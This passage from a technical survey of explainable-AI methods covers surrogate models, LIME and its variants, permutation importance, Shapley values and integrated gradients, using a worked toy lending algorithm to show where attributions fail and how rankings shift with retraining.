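Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) address the missing interactions in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*. They start with TabPFN, a large network trained in advance to make predictions from any small table of data. They mask features in many combinations, record how TabPFN's output changes, and identify which groups of up to three features matter jointly. The groups that appear most often become extra terms in an additive model. Adding one such term, ab, to the lender's linear fit would make it reproduce f exactly.

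Jia and colleagues fit the final model to real outcomes and judge it by its accuracy, so it is not strictly a surrogate. It takes only the list of interactions from TabPFN, the opaque model. Across 44 classification data sets, it had an average rank of 3.05 among nine methods, compared with 3.81 for the usual way of choosing interactions. This suggests that TabPFN found real interactions in the data, but it does not measure how closely the additive model follows TabPFN.

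### A comparison on random forests

Until recently, only small studies had compared these methods. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods for turning a random forest into something readable and, for reference, an ordinary decision tree. They used 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and 67 public data sets. The forest predicts a number in 28 of the data sets, as f does when it computes a score, and assigns a class in the other 39, as in a decision. To keep most of the trees to a similar size, the researchers required every leaf to hold at least a tenth of the training cases.

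Most of the methods fit a new model to the forest's predictions, but others work from the forest's own trees. A representative tree, for example, is either the existing tree most similar to the rest or a new one built to resemble them all. The researchers measured how closely each method matched the forest's predictions and the forest's use of variables.

| Method | What the reader gets | Result |
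|---|---|---|
| SLIM | A short tree with a separate weighted sum in each leaf | Closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 numerical data sets |
| Linear model | One weighted sum | Among the three closest on 14 of the 28, but closer than SLIM on only three |
| inTrees | An ordered list of rules taken from the forest's trees | Best average rank for matching the forest's classes on the other 39 |
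| Most representative tree | One tree from the forest | Closest match in the variables used, but a poor match for numerical predictions |
| Artificial representative tree | A new tree built to resemble the forest's trees | Smallest, with two to five decisions in the simulations |

SLIM's success makes sense for algorithms like the lender's. A tree that splits once on income and fits a sum in each leaf gives 0.2 + 0.1b for applicants without a steady income and 0.6 + 0.3b for those with one. Both formulas are exact. But a reader has to compare two formulas instead of reading one. Mairhöfer and colleagues acknowledge that their count of splits leaves out the weights in SLIM's leaves, and they recommend the plain linear model where it matches about as well as SLIM.

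Most importantly, the two kinds of match often did not occur together. In one simulation the class depended on an exclusive-or rule, under which two features matter only in combination. RuleFit, which adds up weighted rules, came closest to the forest's predictions there but used noticeably different variables. The representative tree had the opposite weakness on numerical data, where it matched the forest's variables better than its predictions. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that close predictions do not justify assuming that the forest uses the same variables as the surrogate. The lender's address rule illustrates this problem with invented data, and these results show that it also arises with real methods.

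They also used simulations to count how many relevant and irrelevant variables each surrogate included. In one simulation, only 8 of 100 variables influenced the outcome. A method called node harvest typically included seven of the eight and none of the others, whereas the most representative tree included all 100. The paper treats node harvest's result as the more reliable explanation, which is right for someone studying the data. But the representative tree is part of the forest, so the forest must have used the irrelevant variables too. A surrogate that leaves them out therefore describes the forest less faithfully, even though it gives a clearer picture of what influences the outcome.

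The rankings call for some caution because the researchers mostly used default settings, and a method can rank first by a very small margin. Node harvest produced results on only 13 of the 28 numerical data sets because its software failed on the rest. The available version of SLIM does not handle classes, so the broker, who wants decisions, would have to apply it to the lender's scores and then add the threshold.

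### LIME and surrogates for a single case

A refused applicant may only need a model of the decisions on cases similar to their own. LIME, the local method of Ribeiro and colleagues, relies on the idea that an algorithm too complicated to describe as a whole may still be roughly linear near any given input.

LIME begins by dividing the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of an image. A 1 means that a part is present and a 0 that it is absent, so removing a word changes its 1 to a 0, and "absent" for an image patch means greyed out. LIME then makes thousands of altered copies. For each copy it picks at random how many parts to keep, and then which ones. It converts every copy back into a form the target algorithm accepts, records the target's output, and gives the copy a weight that depends on its closeness to the original. The explanation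 is

ξ(x) = the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

with

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²  and  πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

This is the earlier general objective with a particular choice of weights. The altered copy is z, and z′ is its description in ones and zeros. D is a distance, and the kernel width σ sets how fast a copy's weight falls as it becomes less like the original. Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the penalty λ with a hard limit of K on the number of parts to which g may give nonzero weights. The lasso algorithm selects the K parts, and least squares then sets their weights.

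For the applicant with both advantages there are only four possible copies. If the weight halves with each changed feature, the applicant's own case counts 1, the two cases with one advantage count ½ each, and the case with neither counts ¼. This corresponds to a σ of about 1.2 when D² is the number of changed features. The weighted fit is

0.111 + 0.533a + 0.233b

A sum without an interaction term cannot fit every case exactly, and the weights determine how the error is distributed among the cases. The error is 0.022 for the applicant, 0.044 for cases with one changed feature and 0.089 for the case with both changed.

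Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose important features they already knew, namely sparse regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 percent of those words. These models were much simpler than the ones people usually need explained, so the test shows that LIME works under favourable conditions.

Another experiment tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. At first, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the patches LIME highlighted, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But all the students had taken a machine learning course, and a picture could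 make this flaw obvious.

The same paper describes two ways LIME can fail. First, the parts may be unable to represent what determines the target's output. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no set of present or absent patches can explain the label. Second, the target may be strongly nonlinear even close to the case, so that no weighted sum fits it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring how well the surrogate matches the target on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

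### Better sampling and curved surrogates

Researchers have since revised almost every step of LIME. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists 13 earlier variants. DLIME replaces random copies with a fixed selection, so that the same case always gets the same explanation. OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances a close fit against stable results. LORE fits a small decision tree instead of a linear model. Most of the variants still use some form of linear model. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos propose a tree with gradual splits, trained like a neural network, because both linear models and ordinary trees can miss complicated boundaries.

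*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, December 2025) measured the gain from such changes. Its method, HF-LIME, makes two. It draws samples from a ball around the case, whereas LIME samples widely and gives distant samples little weight. It also replaces LIME's straight-line fit with connected straight segments built from hinge functions, which are zero on one side of a chosen point and rise steadily on the other. For instance, a hinge at an income of $30,000 can represent a score that is flat below that level and climbs above it.

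The researchers compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, a 2023 method that uses the same kind of sampling as HF-LIME but keeps LIME's linear fit. They used five data sets, three types of target model and six kernel widths, and tested every surrogate on 50,000 new samples near each case. On average, LEMON's error was 47 percent lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 64.8 percent lower than LIME's and 32 percent lower than LEMON's. LEMON differs from LIME mainly in its sampling, so better sampling accounts for more of the improvement than curved surrogates do.

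Their results for credit data with 15 features indicate how large the errors are. The figures are typical differences (root mean squared errors) between the surrogate's output and the target's predicted probability.

| Kernel width | Forest: LIME | Forest: LEMON | Forest: HF-LIME | Network: LIME | Network: LEMON | Network: HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
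| 1.0 | 0.169 | 0.150 | 0.074 | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| 2.9 (LIME's default) | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |

At the default width, LIME's error for the neural network is 0.650 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always guessing 0.5, without looking at the network, would never be off by more than 0.5. A linear surrogate this inaccurate explains nothing about the network's probabilities in that neighbourhood, although its weights would look just as definite on a chart as those of an accurate one. The curved surrogate reduced the error a good deal for the forest but very little for the network, where an error of about 0.3 remained.

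Two details of the study favour HF-LIME. The test samples came from the same kind of ball that HF-LIME and LEMON trained on, which puts LIME at a disadvantage. The error figures also describe the complete surrogate, including its hinges, but the method's final output adds the hinge weights into one number per feature, so a user who sees only those numbers does not see the bends that made the surrogate accurate. Contrary to the paper's summary, HF-LIME did not have the lowest error in every case. For a network trained on breast cancer data, at the default width, LEMON's error was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287.

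### The neighbourhood as part of the explanation

In the table above, the error generally grows as the neighbourhood widens. A narrower neighbourhood might therefore seem better, but changing the width also changes what the explanation is about. The lender's algorithm is small enough to show exactly how. Let w be the factor by which the weight falls for each changed feature. For the applicant with both advantages, the fitted weights are

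income: 0.6 − 0.2w/(1 + w)  and  low debt: 0.3 − 0.2w/(1 + w)

| Factor w | Surrogate | Error for this applicant | Error for an applicant with neither advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all cases count equally) | 0.15 + 0.5a + 0.2b | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1/2 | 0.111 + 0.533a + 0.233b | 0.022 | 0.089 |
| 1/10 | 0.035 + 0.582a + 0.282b | 0.002 | 0.165 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.6a + 0.3b | 0 | 0.2 |

The top row is the global fit. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the weights approach 0.6 and 0.3, the amounts this applicant's score would fall if they lost one advantage or the other. The surrogate becomes exact for this applicant and steadily less accurate for people unlike them. Around the applicant with neither advantage, the weights approach 0.4 and 0.1.

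The effect of low debt on the score is therefore 0.1, 0.2, 0.233 or 0.3, depending on which case is at the centre of the neighbourhood and how large the neighbourhood is. All four values are calculated correctly, so a report that "low debt added 0.233 to the score" is incomplete unless it specifies the neighbourhood.

No neighbourhood width is obviously right for a real target. A random forest's score moves in steps, so a small enough neighbourhood contains no step, and every weight is zero. In a narrow neighbourhood, few samples may be close enough to count, and the explanation can change from one run to the next. A wide neighbourhood gives steadier weights, but they describe an average over cases that may have little to do with the person asking. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists the sampling distribution, the definition of closeness and the kernel width as major influences on LIME's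 results, and notes that the width is especially hard to set with many features.

In practice, analysts use the same name for very different neighbourhoods. LIME's default width is three quarters of the square root of the number of features, which Shrestha and colleagues consider too large to be truly local. With 13 features, the width is about 2.7, and a sample one unit away from the case keeps 87 percent of the full weight. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used LIME with a width of 0.1, which would give the same sample practically no weight. It used 200 samples per case, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues had used 15,000 in their experiments. Two analysts following these two practices could explain the same decision differently without either making a mistake.

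Sampling also weights cases implicitly. A type of case that appears twice as often among the samples has twice the influence on the fit, whatever the kernel. Kernel SHAP, a method related to LIME, sets its samples and weights so that the fitted coefficients estimate Shapley values.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind makes assumptions, and that researchers should publish them along with the numbers. For a local surrogate, they should state how they altered the case, how many samples they used for the fit, how they reduced the samples' weight with distance, and how large the remaining error was. *Context-Adaptive Inference* also recommends reporting the share of test cases for which the local fit is acceptable, and flagging where local and global surrogates disagree. For the lender, such a report would show that low debt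 is worth 0.2 in the global fit and 0.3 in the narrowest fit around the applicant with both advantages, alerting readers to the interaction that neither formula contains.

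## Measuring feature importance, a proxy that makes no decisions

People who look only at the weights of a LIME explanation treat it as a feature-importance measure. Other importance measures produce such numbers without fitting a surrogate model, at least not explicitly. The analyst removes a feature in some sense, records how the output changes, and summarizes the changes as one number per feature.

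A trained model usually can't run with an entry missing, so the analyst has to substitute another value. That choice determines what the importance number means. To compare the main methods, suppose the lender computes f with a neural network. The scores are still 0.2 with neither advantage, 0.6 with only a steady income, 0.3 with only low debt and 0.9 with both, and the threshold is still 0.5.

### Permutation importance

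Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, but it works for any model. The analyst takes a table of cases, shuffles one column, and runs the model again. Shuffling the income column, for example, "removes" income by giving each applicant the income of a randomly chosen applicant.

When the analyst shuffles the lender's income column, about half the applicants get a different value. Their scores move by 0.4 or 0.6, equally often, so the average change over all applicants is ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. Each of these changes reverses a decision, so half the decisions change. Shuffling debt moves half the scores by 0.1 or 0.3, an average of 0.10 over all applicants, and changes no decisions.

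Many analysts measure the change in the model's errors instead. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a feature as

reliance = expected error after shuffling / expected error before shuffling

Suppose, as before, that f makes the right decision for 80 applicants in every 100. After the analyst shuffles income, f approves a random half of the applicants, so it is wrong for about half of them, regardless of how many would repay. Its reliance on income is 0.50/0.20 = 2.5. Its reliance on debt is 0.20/0.20 = 1, which means that f does not rely on debt.

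The error ratio measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature, not how much the feature changes the model's outputs. A feature that changes many decisions without improving them can have a ratio of 1. Fisher and colleagues point out that the ratio can even fall below 1 if the model treats a harmful feature as a helpful one. Someone explaining the algorithm, including its mistakes, should therefore measure changes in output.

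Shuffling a column keeps the frequency of each value but breaks the column's links with the others. In the lender's files, everyone with a steady income lives north of the river, so shuffling income creates applicants unlike any on file, and the model may handle them oddly. The analyst can avoid this by shuffling only among applicants who are alike in other respects. But applicants with the same address also have the same income entry, so this shuffling changes nothing, and income gets an importance of zero although it determines every decision. The restricted version measures what income adds to the other features, and the address already supplies the same information.

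### Shapley values

Permutation importance describes a population. To explain one applicant's score, many analysts use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In this use the features are the players. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in a set S are present. With d features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

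φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the amount that i adds to the score when it joins S. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when the features arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount a feature adds, over all orders of arrival.

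Take the applicant with both advantages and measure from the applicant with neither, so that an absent feature has the value 0.

| Order of arrival | Income adds | Low debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then low debt | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Low debt, then income | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The two values add up to 0.7, the difference between this applicant's score and the baseline score of 0.2. Shapley proved that only this rule always divides the whole difference, gives equal shares to interchangeable features, gives nothing to a feature that never changes the outcome, and adds each feature's shares when two games are added together.

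That uniqueness holds only for a given v, and a different v can give different Shapley values. If the baseline is the applicant with only a steady income, income gets 0 and low debt gets 0.3. Analysts often average over all applicants' values for the absent features instead of fixing one baseline. The starting score is then the mean score, 0.5, and the Shapley values are 0.275 for income and 0.125 for low debt.

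When features are correlated, it matters whether the analyst fills in an absent feature with values from all applicants or only from those who share the values already present. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP values using only the matching applicants, but its main estimation method assumes that features are independent, which amounts to using all applicants.

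The choice of applicants used to fill in missing values can change how much credit the address gets. Suppose an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. For an approved applicant who lives north of the river, income gets 0.5 and the address gets 0 if the analyst fills in values from all applicants. If the analyst uses only matching applicants, the address alone is enough to predict the approval, so income and address get 0.25 each, even though f never used the address in this decision.

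Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over this choice. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour filling in values from everyone, because the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that this tests the model on combinations that never occur. Filling in from everyone seems better for explaining what f computes, since it gives no credit to a feature that f ignores. The alternative suits a regulator concerned with indirect influence.

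Computing Shapley values exactly requires a score for every set of features, which is generally impractical with more than about twenty features. Analysts therefore estimate the values from a sample of sets, except for some kinds of model, such as ensembles of decision trees, for which faster exact methods exist.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A neural network offers another route, because it accepts values between 0 and 1 even though no applicant has half a steady income. The *gradient* is the set of rates at which the score changes as each input changes:

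∂f/∂a = 0.4 + 0.2b  and  ∂f/∂b = 0.1 + 0.2a

For the applicant with both advantages, the gradient is 0.6 for income and 0.3 for debt. For the applicant with neither, it is 0.4 for income and 0.1 for debt. Software can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, however many inputs there are. The gradient measures the effect of changing an input by an amount too small for any real applicant to make, rather than the effect of removing it. It has to be computed on the score because the decision is constant on either side of the threshold, so the decision's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

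A gradient-based score can also be zero for a feature that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a small network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input, x, goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though increasing x from 0 raised the output to 1.

Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

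IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat example the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. "Removing" a feature now means moving it gradually to its baseline value, together with all the others. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′). According to Sundararajan and colleagues, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough in practice.

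For the applicant with both advantages, compared with one who has neither, integrated gradients gives income 0.5, the average of 0.4 + 0.2α along the path, and gives low debt 0.2. These match the Shapley values, but the two methods don't always agree. If a model returns the smaller of its two inputs, and the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients attributes the entire change to the input that reached 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

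Integrated gradients also depend on the network's outputs for inputs that never occur. Suppose another network computes 0.2 + 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.2ab². It gives every applicant the same score as f, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. Yet its integrated gradients are about 0.467 for a and 0.233 for b. These differ from f's because the two networks give different scores when b is between 0 and 1, though no applicant has such a value.

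The attributions also depend on the baseline. A black image is a common choice for pictures, but the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so black pixels then receive no attribution, however much the network relies on them. The original paper argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to treat symmetric features equally. Other researchers found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later gave four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. These conditions don't determine the baseline, so the user still has to choose it, as with Shapley values.

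### What each number preserves

As a proxy for f, each measure preserves a different property.

| Measure | How the analyst removes a feature | Property of f preserved | Income | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, by score | Gives each applicant another's value | Average change in score | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Permutation, by decision | Gives each applicant another's value | Share of decisions that change | ½ | 0 |
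| Shapley values, from neither | Sets it to the baseline, in every order | A division of the difference between two scores | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gradient, at both | Removes nothing | Slope of the score at one point | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients, from neither | Moves all features to the baseline together | Slopes added up along one line | 0.5 | 0.2 |

All five rows put income ahead of debt, so bar charts of them would look much the same.

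### Why the numbers do not fix the decisions

Suppose that a rival lender uses the same threshold of 0.5 but a different algorithm.

| Applicant | Lender's score | Lender's decision | Rival's score | Rival's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | Refuse | 0.2 | Refuse |
| Steady income only | 0.6 | Approve | 0.45 | Refuse |
| Low debt only | 0.3 | Refuse | 0.15 | Refuse |
| Both | 0.9 | Approve | 0.9 | Approve |

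For the applicant with both advantages, the rival's Shapley values are

income: ½ × [(0.45 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.15)] = ½ × (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.5

low debt: ½ × [(0.15 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.45)] = ½ × (−0.05 + 0.45) = 0.2

The two lenders have the same baseline score, the same final score and the same two attributions, but they decide differently about an applicant with only a steady income. No procedure can recover both lenders' decisions from those numbers alone, because it would have to give two different answers to the same input.

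A feature with a positive attribution can still lower some applicants' scores. Low debt has an attribution of 0.2 for both algorithms, but it lowers the rival's score from 0.2 to 0.15 for an applicant without a steady income.

There are infinitely many such rivals. Subtracting any number t from both of the lender's middle scores changes them to 0.6 − t and 0.3 − t but leaves the Shapley values at 0.5 and 0.2, because each feature's contribution falls by t when it is added first and rises by t when it is added second. The rival above has t = 0.15. With t = −0.25, the middle scores are 0.85 and 0.55, and the algorithm approves both applicants. The attributions determine the gap of 0.3 between the middle scores, but not the scores themselves.

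With more features, Shapley values leave much more of the model's behavior undetermined. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations, each with its own score, but the explanation gives only 31 numbers, a baseline and thirty Shapley values.

Similar arguments work for the other measures. Replacing every score s with 1 − s reverses all the lender's decisions, but shuffling gives the same results. Subtracting 0.15 from every score leaves every gradient unchanged, but the applicant with only a steady income drops to 0.45 and is refused. Permutation importance by decision does distinguish the lender from the rival in the table, since shuffling either feature changes a quarter of the rival's decisions. So a second importance measure can rule out some algorithms that fit the first, but it still doesn't show what the decisions are.

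### Turning importance numbers into a surrogate

As with the global linear fit, a starting value and an instruction to add turn the Shapley values into a model that can decide. Lundberg and Lee call it an "explanation model" and write it as

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The intercept φ₀ is the starting score. For the lender this gives 0.2 + 0.5a + 0.2b, which assigns scores of 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9. Compared with the threshold, these reproduce all of the lender's decisions. The same formula is also the explanation model for the rival, where it wrongly approves the applicant with only a steady income. It has become a surrogate model in both cases, with a fidelity of 100 percent in one and 75 percent in the other.

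The global linear fit, 0.15 + 0.5a + 0.2b, has the same weights as the explanation model but a lower intercept. Its error is the same size for all four types of applicant, whereas the explanation model is exact for the baseline applicant and the applicant with both advantages, and off by 0.1 for the other two.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses "proxy" and "surrogate" both for helper models that mimic the whole target and for those that approximate only its attributions, noting that the two are often hard to separate. One practical test is whether a reader can calculate an output for a new applicant from the report, which a bar chart of SHAP values usually doesn't allow.

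*KernelSHAP*, Lundberg and Lee's estimation method, makes the connection explicit by fitting the explanation model directly. Like LIME, it switches features on and off, records the target's outputs and fits a weighted sum. The difference is in the weights. With M features, of which a given altered case keeps k, the weight is

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The weight is infinite when the case keeps every feature or none, which forces the fit to be exact there. With ten features, a case that keeps one or nine has 70 times the weight of a case that keeps five. LIME's weights, by contrast, simply fall with distance from the original.

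For the lender, the exact match at the two ends requires φ₀ = 0.2 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 0.7. The two middle cases have equal weight, so KernelSHAP minimises

(0.4 − φ₁)² + (0.1 − φ₂)²

Substituting φ₂ = 0.7 − φ₁ turns this into (φ₁ − 0.4)² + (φ₁ − 0.6)², which is smallest at φ₁ = 0.5. Ordinary regression therefore gives the same value as averaging over orders of arrival.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extended this result to eight methods. They proved that each method finds the linear model that best approximates the target near a case, under suitable definitions of "near" and "best".

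| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random changes to the case | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad, an average of gradients | Larger random changes | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a continuous version of LIME | Larger random changes | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | The case scaled down by factors from 1 to 0 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | The case scaled down very slightly | Slopes |
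| Occlusion | Single features switched on or off | Outputs |
| LIME | Subsets of features, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Subsets of features, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

The importance measures Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation do not fit the scheme. Guided backpropagation's maps barely change even when researchers randomise the network's weights. Permutation importance does not fit either, because it describes a population and the scheme covers single cases.

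Matching the target's slopes doesn't determine the proxy's intercept. Han and colleagues suggest using the target's output for an all-zero input, which is right if the target is linear. For the lender, combining that intercept with the gradient at the applicant with both advantages would give 0.2 + 0.6a + 0.3b. This proxy gives that applicant 1.1 instead of the correct 0.9, and gives 0.5 to an applicant with only low debt, whom it approves by mistake. With an intercept of 0, the same weights give the right score to the applicant with both advantages and the right decision for every applicant.

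Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let D be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least D. For the lender, D is 0.05, the error of the global linear fit, so every linear explanation that is exact for one applicant is off by at least 0.05 for someone else. If the target is linear, D is zero and the theorem imposes no limit.

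Even then, the methods measure different things. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to the score for each thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns $40,000. The gradient is 0.01, which is the effect of another thousand dollars. Integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, measured from an income of zero, give 0.4, which is the contribution of the whole income. Han and colleagues recommend the methods that return 0.01 for continuous data, because those recover the model's weights. This seems too strict, since a reader may well want to know what the whole income contributed, but anyone reporting a figure has to specify which of the two it is.

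Their experiments also showed how easily a test can favour one method. On a network that predicted life expectancy, they disturbed the features each method had ranked as least important. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients did best, but with random noise added instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. This result supports their explanation of why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

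### Inferring the effect of a small change

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. The paper proves that such inferences can be no better than guesses for any attribution method that is complete and linear. *Complete* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. *Linear* means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

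The problem arises even with one feature. Suppose income is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, the baseline is an income of 0 with a score of 0.2, and an applicant has an income of 5 and a score of 0.6. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the two scores, 0.4. One algorithm might reach 0.6 by rising 0.08 for every unit of income. Another might rise to 0.7 at an income of 4 and then fall by 0.1 per unit. A little more income would raise the applicant's score under the first algorithm and lower it under the second, but the attribution is 0.4 in both cases. The gradient at the applicant's income, 0.08 or −0.1, would distinguish them.

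The general theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the case and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Then, for any attribution and any local behaviour, some model in the set has both. If someone uses the attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with the feature near the case, their chance of recognising a rising model and their chance of recognising a falling one, each taken for the least favourable model, add up to at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin.

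The worst-case model may be one that ordinary training never produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, changed individual features by up to a tenth of their range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction and size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular data sets, possibly because those networks had learned simple functions. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

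The theorem does not cover the lender's two yes-or-no features, which have no neighbouring values. How much a reader can learn from attributions also depends on what they already know. A reader who knew that an algorithm had no interactions could work out all four scores from the baseline and the Shapley values. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more generally that common explanations are uninformative under weak assumptions about the algorithm being explained, and become informative when people can assume that it is simple or robust. It conjectures that an algorithm has useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple.

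*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving each group a joint attribution instead.

### Rankings that change with retraining

Correlated features cause a different problem when a lender retrains its model. In the lender's files, a steady income always goes with a northern address, so a network trained from one random starting point might rely mainly on income and a network trained from another mainly on the address. Both would fit the files equally well.

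Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has a larger attribution in that model. It is *stable* if it is the same for every model, and *complete* if it has no ties. Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" in an unrelated sense.

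To prove this, suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it puts either income or the address on top, say income. Because it is stable, it puts income on top for every model, including the network that relies mainly on the address. But a ranking faithful to that network would put the address on top, so no ranking can have all three properties.

Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. The central theorem assumes only that for any two features in a correlated group, some model ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. They misread an earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns what people can infer from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues describe it as proving that the two properties can't coexist, but SHAP has both.

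The contradiction follows almost directly from the definitions, so the theorem's practical importance depends on how often retraining reverses a ranking. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public data sets. In one experiment, they trained 50 sets of boosted decision trees on breast cancer data. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48 percent of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2 percent. The ranking of two features is therefore close to random only when they are both highly correlated and about equally important.

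Some of the measured instability came from the experiment itself, because each model also had its own test cases. When the researchers used the same test cases for every model, the share of feature pairs that often swapped order fell from 37 to 23 percent. In their comparison, 91 percent of pairs were unstable under permutation importance, compared with 41 percent under SHAP.

The theorem is less of an obstacle to explaining a single algorithm, because the lender's f is fixed and a ranking of its features can be both faithful to f and complete. Stability matters when people want a conclusion that still holds after the model is retrained, such as which features drive lending decisions in general. It also matters when a lender updates its model every month and gives each refused applicant a main reason.

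### Averages, warnings and narrower questions

One remedy is to average over models. Caraker and colleagues' method, DASH, trains perhaps 25 models with different random seeds and averages the size of their SHAP values. In simulations with correlated features, this reduced the rate at which pairs of features swapped places in the ranking from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent. On German credit data, the applicant's type of job and ownership of a telephone swapped in 40 percent of comparisons between single models and in none between averages of 25. Features that are closer in importance require averaging more models. Credit card bills from two neighbouring months in Taiwan still swapped in 16 percent of comparisons between averages of 25.

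For the two tumour measures, the rate was 45 percent with one model, 30 percent with 25 and zero with 50. The zero may mean little, because the researchers had only 50 models, so any two sets of 50 different models would have been the same set.

The average also describes a family of models, most of which were never used to make decisions, and it may be wrong about the one used to refuse a particular applicant. Caraker and colleagues recognise this, and for work on a specific deployed model they recommend reporting its own SHAP values beside the average, with a warning about instability. They suggest identifying the correlated features, giving the estimated rate of swapping and telling readers to treat those features as interchangeable. A report can also give the total for the group, which tends to be more stable than the way it is divided among the features.

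Fisher and colleagues report a range for a feature's importance instead of an average. They consider every model in a chosen class that predicts nearly as well as a reference model, and find the lowest and highest reliance on the feature among them. They applied this to COMPAS, whose workings are secret, using surrogate models that predict its scores to bound how much it relies on race, sex and features that stand in for them. They concluded that these features were probably not the dominant factors in the score. The conclusion depends on their stated assumption that at least one well-performing model in the class relies on them as much as COMPAS does.

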